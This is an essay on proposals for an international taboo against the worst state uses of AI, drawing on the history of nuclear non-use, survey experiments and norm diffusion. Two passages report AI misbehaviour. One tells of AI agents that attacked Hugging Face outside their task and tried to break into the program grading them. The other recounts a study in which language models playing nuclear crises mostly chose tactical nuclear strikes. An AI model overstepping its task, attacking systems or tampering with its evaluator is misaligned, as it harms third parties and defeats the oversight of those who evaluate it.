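# Taboos against the misuse of AI as a restraint between rival states

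## What a taboo between states is, and the AI race it is meant to restrain

A taboo between states is a shared understanding that some act is out of the question, which governments respect even when breaking it would bring them an advantage. The usual example is the taboo against nuclear weapons, which no government has used in war since 1945. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, proposed that states build a similar taboo against the worst uses of artificial intelligence. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, a US company that develops some of the most capable AI systems, and he made the proposal while the United States and China were competing to lead in the technology. A taboo is an awkward fit for that competition because it governs how states use a technology rather than who builds it first.

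### Norm, taboo, law and deterrence

Political scientists broadly agree that a norm is a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", as Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) put it in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. Only some norms are written into treaties. A norm differs from a habit because it carries a sense that one ought to comply. Other states disapprove when a government breaks a norm, and nobody remarks on compliance when the norm is very deeply held. Norms also show in what governments say. Finnemore and Sikkink cite US officials who explained why they had to keep using landmines in Korea, which they would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against mines. The example shows that a state can recognise a norm and still act against it, so the strength of a norm and the conduct of states need separate study.

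A taboo is the strongest kind of norm. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) describes it as an especially forceful prohibition that protects people from something they regard as dangerous. The nuclear taboo has a bright line, a limit simple enough that everyone can tell whether a state has crossed it. It has also acquired what Tannenwald calls "taken-for-grantedness". The practical test for this is whether officials normally rule the act out without weighing its advantages and disadvantages. Tannenwald rightly treats the taboo as a belief about using nuclear weapons rather than the record of non-use, since states may go decades without using a weapon merely because they have no occasion to.

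Law and deterrence restrain states differently from a taboo. A treaty binds the states that join it whether or not their officials feel revulsion at what it bans, and a taboo can exist without a treaty. When Tannenwald wrote in 2005, for example, international law expressly banned the use of chemical weapons but had no equivalent ban for nuclear weapons. *Norms and Deterrence* (Price and Tannenwald, 1996) defines deterrence as dissuading another side from something it would otherwise want to do by threatening consequences it could not accept.

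Governments at war may leave their poison gas in storage for different reasons. One government might hold back because the enemy also has gas and has promised to retaliate with it. That reason disappears if the enemy no longer has gas. Another might have ratified a treaty against gas, and its generals drop a plan to use it when the lawyers object. That restraint lasts as long as the government cares about keeping the treaty. In a third government, staff officers might list the options for the next offensive without including gas, and an officer who proposed it would harm his own standing. Only the third government is observing a taboo in the strict sense, though an outside observer would see the same unused stocks in all three cases.

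In practice, states hold back for a mix of reasons. The standard histories of the Second World War, as Price and Tannenwald summarise them, attribute the absence of gas from its battlefields to mutual warnings of retaliation, an abhorrence reinforced by public opinion and the Geneva Protocol (the 1925 treaty against using gas), and armed forces that had not prepared for chemical war. But fear of retaliation does not explain why the United States did not use gas against Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands, where it would have been highly effective and the United States faced no threat of a reply in kind. Using gas there was not unthinkable in Washington, since General George Marshall proposed it in 1945. By the strict test, this was a powerful norm that fell somewhat short of a taboo. Tannenwald observes in *The Nuclear Taboo* that retaliation also does not explain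 why Britain left its nuclear weapons unused in the Falklands.

Price and Tannenwald go further and argue that deterrence itself depended on the norm. Incendiary raids on cities and submarine attacks on civilian shipping were also horrible, yet fear of retaliation did not stop governments from ordering them. They argue that governments dreaded gas in particular because statesmen had long set it apart from other weapons and spoken of its use as a threshold, and because this talk, together with the law, had kept armies from adopting gas as ordinary equipment.

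A sceptic will object that states give up only weapons they do not need. Price and Tannenwald note that militaries have judged gas useful many times, which is a fair reply but does not fully answer the objection. Gas depends on the wind and burdens supply lines, so a government can give it up more easily than a weapon it expects to decide wars. Many people in government now expect AI to decide wars.

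### Why states might race

A race is a competition in which each side develops a technology faster, or with less care, because it fears the other will finish first. Each side also wants the advantage that winning would bring. Amodei is most concerned about what he calls powerful AI, a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work unsupervised for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He compares it to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he writes that a state with such a system, facing a rival three years behind, might resemble Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. The lead could also grow, because each generation of AI can help to design and train the next, so a state that came second might never catch up.

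People who raise the matter think time is short. In January Amodei cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic's best model at the time could complete tasks that take a person about four hours, with a 50% success rate. By June he was citing Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, as proof that AI systems had become strategically important, because it had upset the balance between attackers and defenders of computer networks. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. METR's estimate comes from outside Anthropic, but the other two judgements are Amodei's own, and he sells the technology, though he also sees more of it than most people do.

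A state loses a lot by coming second if the prize for coming first is large. Donald Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Amodei himself wrote in January that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

Care is the easiest thing for each side to give up. Testing a system before release takes months that a rival may not spend, and Amodei concedes that building AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead. Suppose two governments each choose between going carefully and going fast. Each would rather that both go carefully than that both go fast. But a careful government falls behind a fast one, so if either expects the other to go fast, it does too. If a government would go carefully once it knew its rival was doing so, fear alone drives the race,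 and trustworthy information about the rival could calm it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If the government would instead take the chance to pull ahead, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Information won't solve that; something has to change what each side gains by going fast or loses by holding back. Trump's remark sounds like the reasoning of a government in a prisoner's dilemma.

Mistrust also affects how each side interprets a proposal for restraint. When Amodei called in September for slower AI development, he also proposed measures to keep advanced chips from China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the state-run China Daily interpreted one of the aims as "to blunt China's AI advance", and warned that treating AI as a zero-sum contest would make cooperation harder. *Targeting China’s AI*, in the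 state-run Global Times, called the plan a "Cold War playbook". Both newspapers objected that an American had proposed restraint on terms that would leave America ahead, but neither denied that AI carries risks.

Some critics doubt the premise of the AI race. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by what margin and for how long, to count as "leading" in AI. He also asks why a better model should outweigh manufacturing, energy or alliances, and how Beijing would react to an overwhelming American advantage. These are good questions, and nobody has settled them. But a race only requires governments to believe that leading matters, and they can compete just as hard if that belief is mistaken.

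### Amodei's proposal of January 2026

*The Adolescence of Technology* appeared on 26 January 2026 and is about 20,000 words long. It proposes the taboo, in two steps, in a single paragraph within a list of defences against governments or others who might use AI to seize or entrench power.

Amodei wants democracies to go first by drawing a hard line against abuses by their own governments. He thinks they should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them resemble their autocratic adversaries. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely, and would place strict safeguards on AI for strategic decisions and on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action). He thinks existing law is not enough. The US Constitution probably does not stop the government from recording conversations in public places.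 Until recently no agency could have sorted through so much speech, but AI could transcribe it all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He therefore supports new civil liberties legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment. In June he added more specific measures, including a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

Next, democracies would use that precedent to create an international taboo against the worst abuses of powerful AI. Amodei argues that large-scale surveillance, mass propaganda and certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons should, in some cases, count as crimes against humanity, the legal category for widespread or systematic attacks on civilians. Leaders and officials could then face prosecution as individuals, whereas an ordinary arms treaty places its duties on states.

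Amodei admits that the "current political winds" have turned against international cooperation and norms, and he describes himself as a sceptic about most kinds of international cooperation on AI. He makes the proposal anyway because he thinks the need is great. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, cautions that the remedies in the essay suit Anthropic's market position as the safety-minded company. Kahn does not accuse Amodei of insincerity, and Anthropic's commercial interest in his argument does not make it wrong.

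The order of the steps makes sense, because a government that sorts its own citizens by loyalty is badly placed to condemn another for doing so. Finnemore and Sikkink also find that many international norms, including women's suffrage, began as domestic ones. The nuclear precedent only partly supports Amodei. Price and Tannenwald trace the nuclear taboo mainly to the United States, from which it spread, but Tannenwald shows that the US government long resisted it, while a popular movement and states without nuclear weapons pressed for it. American society was an early source of the taboo, but the US government did not bind itself first.

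The proposal is weakest where it extends the taboo from democracies to their rivals. Amodei frames the taboo as a norm against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and sets out a stronger version of his position in which autocracy itself becomes unacceptable once powerful AI exists. Leaders in Beijing could reasonably take this as a demand to give up their form of government. By June Amodei had made rejecting AI-powered repression a condition for joining a coalition of democracies, which other countries might enter later. Such a coalition could establish a real norm among its members, but the norm would restrain rivals only if it also held outside the coalition.

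### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means that people or governments deliberately use an AI system to cause grave harm, while loss of control means that the system acts against its operators' wishes. Amodei treats the two as separate dangers, and within misuse he distinguishes terrorists who want to destroy from governments or companies that want to seize power.

The distinction limits what a taboo can do, because a taboo works on people who are deciding whether to act. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to the US company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. According to Amodei, nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which had nothing to do with their task, and they also tried to break into the program that was grading their performance. No official ordered the attack, so there was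 no decision for a taboo to prevent. A norm could still apply to the people who build and test such systems carelessly, but it would govern development rather than misuse, and would place a much heavier burden on states in a race.

### A rule about use in a contest over development

A ban on use forbids states to use a technology but lets them develop and keep it, while a ban on possession forbids developing, making or keeping it. The nuclear taboo is a ban on use. Tannenwald notes that it does not entirely rule out acquiring nuclear weapons or openly preparing to use them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep theirs pending disarmament.

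Amodei's taboo is also about use. A government could comply fully, spying on no one and deploying no autonomous weapons, while training ever larger AI systems as fast as its chips allowed. This would alarm a rival without breaching the taboo. The rival could not judge the purpose of the work from the work itself, because AI is dual-use. The same system may both sort a population's conversations by loyalty and design its medicines. A state that gave up gas lost little besides a weapon, but one that gave up powerful AI would also forgo the medicines and economic growth, so a ban on possession is much harder to ask for.

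A taboo on use might still affect the race indirectly. A government fears coming second partly because of what the winner would do with its lead. If it could rely on the winner not to conquer or subjugate others, it would have less to fear from losing and less reason to rush. But it would have to trust the winner to observe the taboo even after becoming strong enough to break it.

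## How a taboo restrains a government: the non-use of nuclear weapons

The United States won the first nuclear race and was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It stayed well ahead of the Soviet Union for years afterwards and fought several wars against countries that had no nuclear weapons, but it never used its own in those wars. Its record is the best evidence we have on whether a state strong enough to break a taboo will keep to it, although scholars disagree about how much of the restraint, if any, came from a taboo.

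Tannenwald gives the fullest account of how a taboo could have held Washington back. At first, public opinion and allies make nuclear use politically damaging, even for leaders who have no personal objection to it. Later leaders come to believe that using the weapons would be wrong, which changes what the government wants and not only what it would gain or lose by using them. They build this belief into policies and institutions, and eventually officials stop considering nuclear use in most wars.

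### Political cost: Korea and the 1950s

In 1945 nuclear weapons carried no particular stigma. About 86% of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the US Air Force's early plans for future wars included dropping more atomic bombs on cities. President Truman was more troubled by the bombings than his reputation suggests. The day after the attack on Nagasaki he halted further atomic bombing, telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible". He later refused to give the military custody of the bombs, and he recoiled from using them in Korea.

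Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, had fewer scruples. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) recounts that his administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War. Tannenwald attributes Eisenhower's restraint largely to the reaction he expected at home and abroad.

The most convincing evidence for this comes from officials who resented the constraint. In April 1953 the State Department wanted to "reduce the moral stigma" of atomic weapons. That October, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told a closed meeting of the National Security Council that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". Dulles wanted to be free to use the weapons, so he had no motive to invent an obstacle.

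Allied opinion gave the United States another reason not to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz (2024) quotes an early Cold War assessment that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that a larger share of Western Europeans would doubt that it was just. In 1957 Dulles told the council that Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, objected to nuclear weapons on religious grounds, and that the United States could not disregard such opinion. He warned that if the United States used them in a local conflict, the world would see it as "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier". A year later Eisenhower estimated that two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed his policy of massive retaliation, which threatened to answer lesser attacks with nuclear weapons.

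Neither man shared the taboo, and a leader who only weighs other people's disapproval against the benefits of using nuclear weapons may decide that some wars justify using them. In October 1953 the administration formally adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". In December 1954 NATO endorsed using tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for battlefields, against a Soviet conventional attack. Opinion helped to restrain Eisenhower in Asian crises where the United States had limited stakes, but it might well not have done so in a war for Western Europe.

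### Belief: Vietnam

Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretaries of defense and state under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, found using nuclear weapons largely unthinkable, for moral and political reasons as well as military ones. Rusk later wrote that the country "would have worn the mark of Cain for generations" if it had used them. Both men indicated that they would never advise a president to use nuclear weapons first, although NATO's official strategy still threatened first use.

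They also acted on their views by blocking the development of small nuclear weapons and having electronic locks fitted to prevent unauthorised launches. A successor with different convictions would therefore have had fewer of the weapons that are easiest to justify using. Treaties had a similar effect. In 1967 the United States accepted its first legal limit on nuclear use when it joined the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone, and in 1978 it promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Tannenwald argues that each such agreement creates another forum in which a government would have to defend a decision to use the bomb, which shifts the burden of proof to whoever proposes using it.

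The Vietnam War tested this restraint. The United States had about 2,400 nuclear weapons on land around the western Pacific at the start of 1963 and about 3,200 by mid-1967, while North Vietnam had none. The United States fought for years and failed, but did not use a nuclear weapon.

The United States had military and political reasons, as well as moral ones, for not using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War* (Tannenwald, 2003) considers them together. In a 1967 study for the Pentagon, a group of physicists concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage in Southeast Asia, and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side obtained such weapons and used them in return.

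Richard Nixon, who became president in 1969, is the harder case. He talked to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, about using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam. Tannenwald takes this as a bluff between two men who did not necessarily share the taboo but knew that other people's beliefs constrained them. That is plausible, but Nixon was still thinking about the idea if he raised it in private. So on her own reading he was responding to political consequences, twenty years after Eisenhower had. Evidently, when its leaders change, a government that believed in the taboo can go back to weighing the consequences of breaking it.

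### An option that officials no longer consider: the Gulf War of 1991

The last of the four cases in Tannenwald's book is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had chemical weapons but no nuclear ones, and by then the Soviet Union was not going to fight on its behalf.

Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled in his memoirs that he told Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, that nuclear weapons were out of the question. Cheney agreed, but asked him to have the option studied anyway to be thorough. Powell's staff found that it would take many small nuclear weapons to do serious damage to a single armoured division spread out in the desert. President George H. W. Bush privately decided not to answer an Iraqi chemical attack with nuclear weapons, but his government left the Iraqis uncertain about how it would respond.

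The conversation is about as close as the American record comes to a taboo in the strict sense, because two officials ruled out nuclear use before looking at any figures. But the figures, when they did look, also supported that decision, and the coalition was confident of winning without nuclear weapons, so it gave up very little by not using them. The war shows that nuclear use was no longer part of American planning, but not what would have happened had the option been attractive.

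### Rival explanations

Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint. After the Soviet Union had built a large arsenal, neither superpower could attack the other without risking its own destruction, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made this clear to both. Tannenwald calls deterrence as a general explanation "either wrong or incomplete", and "incomplete" seems fairer. Deterrence explains US restraint towards North Vietnam and Iraq only if a powerful friend might have retaliated on their behalf. North Vietnam had such a friend, but Iraq hardly did in 1991.

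Another explanation is that nuclear weapons were not much use in the wars that nuclear states fought. The studies of Vietnam and Iraq both support this. But American commanders in the 1950s considered tactical nuclear weapons cheaper and more effective than large conventional forces. Their usefulness also depends partly on the taboo. McNamara and Rusk kept small weapons out of the arsenal, and Carter later shelved one designed for the European battlefield. When a later general reports that no nuclear weapon suits the job, earlier objections to building suitable ones may be part of the reason.

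Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, calls non-use a tradition rather than a taboo. He thinks governments hold back mainly out of prudence, since a first use would set a precedent that could harm them if others followed it. Tannenwald replies that officials spoke of a taboo and felt obliged to observe it. Her argument is strongest where the officials were speaking in private, because a government can easily talk of a taboo in public and may look better for doing so.

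Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations:

- If fear of retaliation does the work, governments should be readier to use nuclear weapons when neither the enemy nor its friends can hit back.
- If the weapons are simply not useful, restraint should fail once commanders can show that they would work better than anything else available.
- A tradition based on precedent should collapse after one clear violation, because everyone else is then free to follow. A taboo could survive if other states condemned the violator and refused to copy it.

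There is some historical evidence on the first point, ambiguous evidence on the second and none on the third. No nuclear state has ever accepted its own destruction rather than use its weapons. Israel perhaps came nearest to facing that choice when Arab states attacked it in 1973. The historian Avner Cohen, whom Tannenwald cites, thinks that Israeli leaders were reluctant to consider nuclear use partly for moral reasons, but they regarded the weapons as a last resort and never reached that point. Tannenwald concedes that the nuclear taboo is more fragile than the incest taboo, which survives many violations, and that it covers almost every use except as a last resort.

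Records from the 1950s are strong evidence that opinion constrained American leaders. The evidence that using nuclear weapons later became unthinkable is weaker, because it relies heavily on a few senior officials and on wars in which nuclear weapons seemed to offer little advantage.

Most of this evidence also comes from one democracy, and a taboo that is strong in one state may be weak in a rival. Leaders who break a taboo risk a political backlash, partly from voters, whom an authoritarian government has less reason to fear. The Soviet Union behaved during its long war in Afghanistan as if it had no nuclear weapons, which suggests that democracy is not essential. But Tannenwald admits it is hard to be certain what Soviet leaders believed. She found India and Pakistan worrying because both had made repeated nuclear threats during crises after their 1998 tests, and some policymakers seemed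 unafraid of nuclear war.

### Causes hidden inside "rational" and "normative"

Scholars usually divide these explanations into rationalist ones, in which leaders hold back because of the consequences, and normative ones, in which they hold back because they believe the act is wrong. Goddard and Larkin argue that each category contains different causes, which lead to different predictions about the future.

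One version of deterrence theory holds that nuclear war would be so destructive that even a small risk of it is enough to restrain a government. Another emphasizes credibility, meaning how likely the enemy is to carry out its threat. A threat deters nobody if the damage would be trivial or if nobody expects the enemy to carry it out. Strategists who think destructiveness matters most can be content with a modest arsenal that is sure to survive an attack. Those who worry about credibility tend to want weapons that a president might plausibly use.

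People may object to nuclear weapons on normative grounds because they think the weapons are wrong in themselves, or because the weapons kill civilians on a huge scale. The second objection weakens if a nuclear strike can avoid killing civilians. Goddard and Larkin add contestation, which most of the research leaves out. Governments usually face several norms at once, and politicians argue over which applies. The winning argument depends on coalitions and persuasion as well as on how widely people accept each norm.

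The causes of non-use lead to different predictions when Goddard and Larkin apply them to precise, low-yield nuclear weapons, which governments are now investing in.

| What restrains the government | What precise, low-yield weapons would do |
|---|---|
| Cost of nuclear war | Make use more likely, because each strike does less damage |
| Credibility of the enemy's threat | Preserve restraint, because the enemy could more plausibly carry out its threat |
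| Taboo on nuclear weapons as such | Preserve restraint, because the weapon is still nuclear |
| Objection to killing civilians | Make use more likely, if leaders believe the weapon spares civilians |
| Contestation between norms | Depends on which arguments leaders make and whether they prevail |

The neutron bomb controversy of 1977–78 suggests that the taboo on nuclear weapons was stronger at the time than the norm against killing civilians. The United States had designed a small warhead with less blast and heat but more radiation. In principle, it met the traditional requirements of a just war better than the large warheads already in the arsenal, so people who objected only to the killing of civilians should have preferred it. Instead, it caused a furor in the United States and Europe because critics feared it would make nuclear weapons seem more usable, and President Carter did not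 put it into production. Tannenwald reasonably counts this as evidence for a taboo on nuclear weapons as such. It also shows that the taboo was contested, since a mobilised movement had to win the argument.

A leader could use the same humanitarian language to justify a precise nuclear strike as the choice that saves lives. Dulles made a similar argument in 1957, when he wrote that nuclear weapons "need not involve vast destruction". People did not believe him, but the weapons have become more accurate since then.

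### The survey experiments

For decades scholars debated the taboo mainly using evidence from archives. More recently they have tested it among the public with survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a story and compare their answers.

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was working on a nuclear weapon at a remote site in Syria, and that the president could destroy the site with either a nuclear or a conventional strike. Both strikes would kill about the same number of civilians. When the two strikes were equally likely to work, roughly one respondent in five preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success and the conventional strike only 45%, about half did. *Atomic Aversion* concludes that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear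 use and decide mainly by military usefulness.

The civilian deaths in that story were relatively few. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) tested much higher numbers. In its scenario, Iran had started a war by attacking an American warship, and the war had reached a stalemate. The president could send troops on to Tehran, with 20,000 American deaths expected, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Sagan and Valentino deliberately made the choice resemble Truman's in 1945. Some respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians and others that it would kill 2 million. In both groups, close to 60% said they would approve if the president ordered the nuclear strike. Most respondents put American troops and war aims first.

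Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found similar results when they surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel in 2022. Goddard and Larkin report that these publics preferred conventional weapons when all else was equal, and supported nuclear ones when they worked better, though less so as civilian deaths rose. This pattern fits people weighing costs and benefits. If they held a taboo in the strict sense, making the nuclear strike more effective would not have changed many minds.

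Other researchers have shown that the answers depend on what respondents know and how they are asked. In 2020, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran an experiment by the same group, adding questions about ethics and the laws of war. They found that norms against attacking civilians did significantly constrain American opinion. In several later experiments, support for nuclear use fell when researchers told respondents about its disadvantages. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such experiments use fictitious stories that leave out real political stakes. They instead built an experiment around Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 presidential election, when voters already had strong feelings about him.

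These objections weaken the estimates of public support for a nuclear strike, but they do not show that most citizens find one unthinkable. Even a person who can be persuaded to oppose a strike by a description of radiation sickness was already weighing whether to support it.

### From the public to its leaders

Survey answers are weak direct evidence of what an experienced leader would do in a crisis. Respondents do not bear a president's responsibility, and they answer in a few minutes with no colleagues to argue with. They are told that a nuclear strike has a 90% chance of success, or that it will end the war. No adviser can promise a president that much, and the president must also think about what allies, enemies and future governments will do.

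The surveys do bear on the first step in Tannenwald's account. That step requires only that leaders expect trouble if they order a nuclear strike, even if the public doesn't find nuclear use unthinkable. A president today who expected most voters to approve of a nuclear strike that saved American troops would expect less trouble at home than Eisenhower did. Allies might still object, though the surveys of Britain and France suggest that their publics might object less than Dulles assumed.

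Most Americans have told pollsters since the mid-1950s that their country should not use nuclear weapons first. Approval of the atomic bombing of Japan fell from 86% in 1945 to just over 50% in 1994, while disapproval rose from about 19% to about 40%. The public rejects first use as a general policy but accepts it in a particular scenario where it saves American lives. This leaves leaders more room in either direction than a single poll suggests, because a president could describe such a scenario to justify using nuclear weapons or appeal to the general principle to justify restraint.

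Researchers have used war games to study people closer to power. Reid Pauly examined Cold War games whose players came from the policymaking elite, and found that they worried about retaliation and about being seen as warmongers. Goddard and Larkin cite this work as support for both deterrence and reputation as explanations for non-use. The finding fits Tannenwald's idea of political cost fairly well, but it is weaker evidence of private conviction, since a player who fears for his reputation may have no moral objection to using nuclear weapons.

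### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with three large language models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each wrote an assessment of the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose from about thirty actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

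At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times, and in two of those cases a rule simulating accidents had raised the model's less extreme choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

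The models mostly treated nuclear use as another means of pressure. They drew a line between limited nuclear strikes and total war, whereas the human taboo forbids a first strike of any size. GPT-5.2 also tried to confine its attacks to military targets, which looks more like an objection to killing civilians than a taboo on nuclear weapons.

The 95% rate of nuclear use in Payne's games is not an estimate of how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons in a crisis. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. More importantly, the rules usually made restraint a losing strategy. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won. Some scenarios also included a warning to the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again. In games without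 a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back, rarely used nuclear weapons, and lost every game it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it always used tactical nuclear weapons and won three-quarters of the time.

The game also left out most of what Tannenwald thinks restrained Washington. Its scoring rules moved territory, wore down armed forces and produced accidents, but imposed no penalty for outraging voters or losing allies. A human player who respected the taboo only to avoid political backlash might have used nuclear weapons in this game too. The models did not bring the conviction that Rusk described to the game. Payne suggests that they may lack human fear, or may have learned from the large Cold War literature in which strategists discuss tactical nuclear weapons as usable. He also suggests that the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, because we have only seen crises that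 ended before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

The study is more relevant to AI advisers than to presidents. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let such models decide on nuclear use, and some governments have promised to keep humans in control of launch. But defence ministries are exploring AI for analysis and planning. An adviser that keeps suggesting limited nuclear strikes would work against the last step in Tannenwald's account, in which leaders no longer consider such strikes an option.

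### The arms race continued under the taboo

Governments built about 125,000 nuclear warheads in the first seventy years of the nuclear age and used two of them in war, both in August 1945. Tannenwald judges that the taboo on using them had largely prevailed by the early 1960s. The taboo continued to strengthen while the arms race expanded the world's stockpile for another two decades, to a peak of roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. The stockpile is still around 12,000 today.

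The taboo was compatible with deterrence because each superpower could agree that nobody should use nuclear weapons and still believe that its own weapons stopped the other from using them. Tannenwald goes further, arguing that the taboo helped to stabilise mutual deterrence by surrounding it with shared expectations and agreements. If so, the taboo made large arsenals easier to live with. It gave neither side a reason to stop building weapons as long as that side thought the other might gain an advantage.

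Arms control imposed some limits on the competition. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963, and in 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences. But the large reductions in warheads came only around the end of the Cold War, when the political conflict behind the arms race had eased. Most of the nuclear states are now modernising their forces, and China is enlarging its arsenal, as Goddard and Larkin point out.

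The arms race might have been worse without the taboo. Tannenwald suggests that a strong taboo makes nuclear weapons less attractive to states that do not have them, which may have kept down the number of competitors. The taboo also affected which weapons the existing competitors built, as the neutron bomb shows. There is much less evidence that it reduced how many they built.

Restraint on the use of nuclear weapons also shifted part of the competition to conventional forces. The Kennedy administration wanted stronger conventional forces so that it could rely less on nuclear ones. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union began a major build-up of tanks and other conventional arms so that it would not have to start using tactical nuclear weapons in a war with NATO.

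## How a taboo is built, and why some attempts fail

Campaigners against nuclear weapons could point to Hiroshima. People who campaign against a newer technology often face a harder task at first, because few governments have heard of the danger and those that have may want to keep the option of using the technology. Some campaigns have succeeded anyway, while others produced rules that states abandoned in the first serious war.

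### From a campaign to a habit

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. A norm emerges when campaigners ("norm entrepreneurs") persuade some governments to adopt it. If enough governments do so, the norm passes a tipping point and others quickly follow in a cascade. The norm is internalised when officials take it for granted, which a taboo in the strict sense requires.

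The rule that armies should spare medical staff and the wounded owes a great deal to Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and bring about the first Geneva Convention. Commanders at the time treated captured doctors and supplies as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning. Campaigners like Dunant need an organisation to work from and governments to take up their cause. They can rarely coerce a powerful state, so they have to persuade it.

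A norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. Twenty countries had given women the vote by 1930, more than eighty years after American campaigners met at Seneca Falls in 1848. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years, including countries with no domestic campaign for it. Support for the ban on anti-personnel landmines grew much faster, from about 60 states in May 1997 to more than 120 that signed the treaty that December.

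Governments that adopt a norm during a cascade often do so because others have. States that already follow the norm praise those that comply and criticise or punish those that don't. A government may care about this because its citizens judge it partly by what other countries say, or because its leaders want to be well regarded. Treaties help by settling what counts as a violation. Afterwards, the norm persists mainly through training and repetition, as each generation of lawyers and officers learns it as part of the job.

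Many norms never reach the tipping point, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has explained why some do or can predict when it will happen. The one-third figure describes past cases and is of little use for predicting the next one. It also matters which states join. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. The norm against landmines spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty. Many countries made and laid mines, so a ban without the United States still covered a lot of them. If only two or three countries can build a technology, a treaty signed by a hundred others will not stop those few from misusing it, although it may make misuse more politically damaging.

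### Explosive bullets and the advantage of an old rule

Campaigners against a weapon that nobody has used have no victims to point to. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan argued against a ban on gas shells, saying that nobody could prove them inhumane before they had been developed. Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons have similarly objected that the harms are hypothetical. But armies find it easier to give up a weapon that they have not yet built into their plans, as Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*.

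The first international ban on a weapon before its widespread use dates from 1868. Several years earlier, armies had acquired a bullet that exploded on hitting something hard, such as an ammunition wagon. By 1867 a new version also exploded in soft targets and inflicted terrible wounds on people. The Russian government offered to renounce such bullets if other states did the same, and convened a conference in St Petersburg. Nineteen states signed the resulting declaration.

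Governments and soldiers agreed on the declaration without a public campaign. They dominated the early law of war, so they had only to convince one another. Russia had suffered enormous casualties in the Crimean War, but it may also have wanted to stop a new weapon from spreading through Europe's armies. Britain, which relied on technology to make up for its small army, secured a clause limiting the declaration to wars between signatories. The signatories were all European, so British troops could still use explosive bullets in colonial wars.

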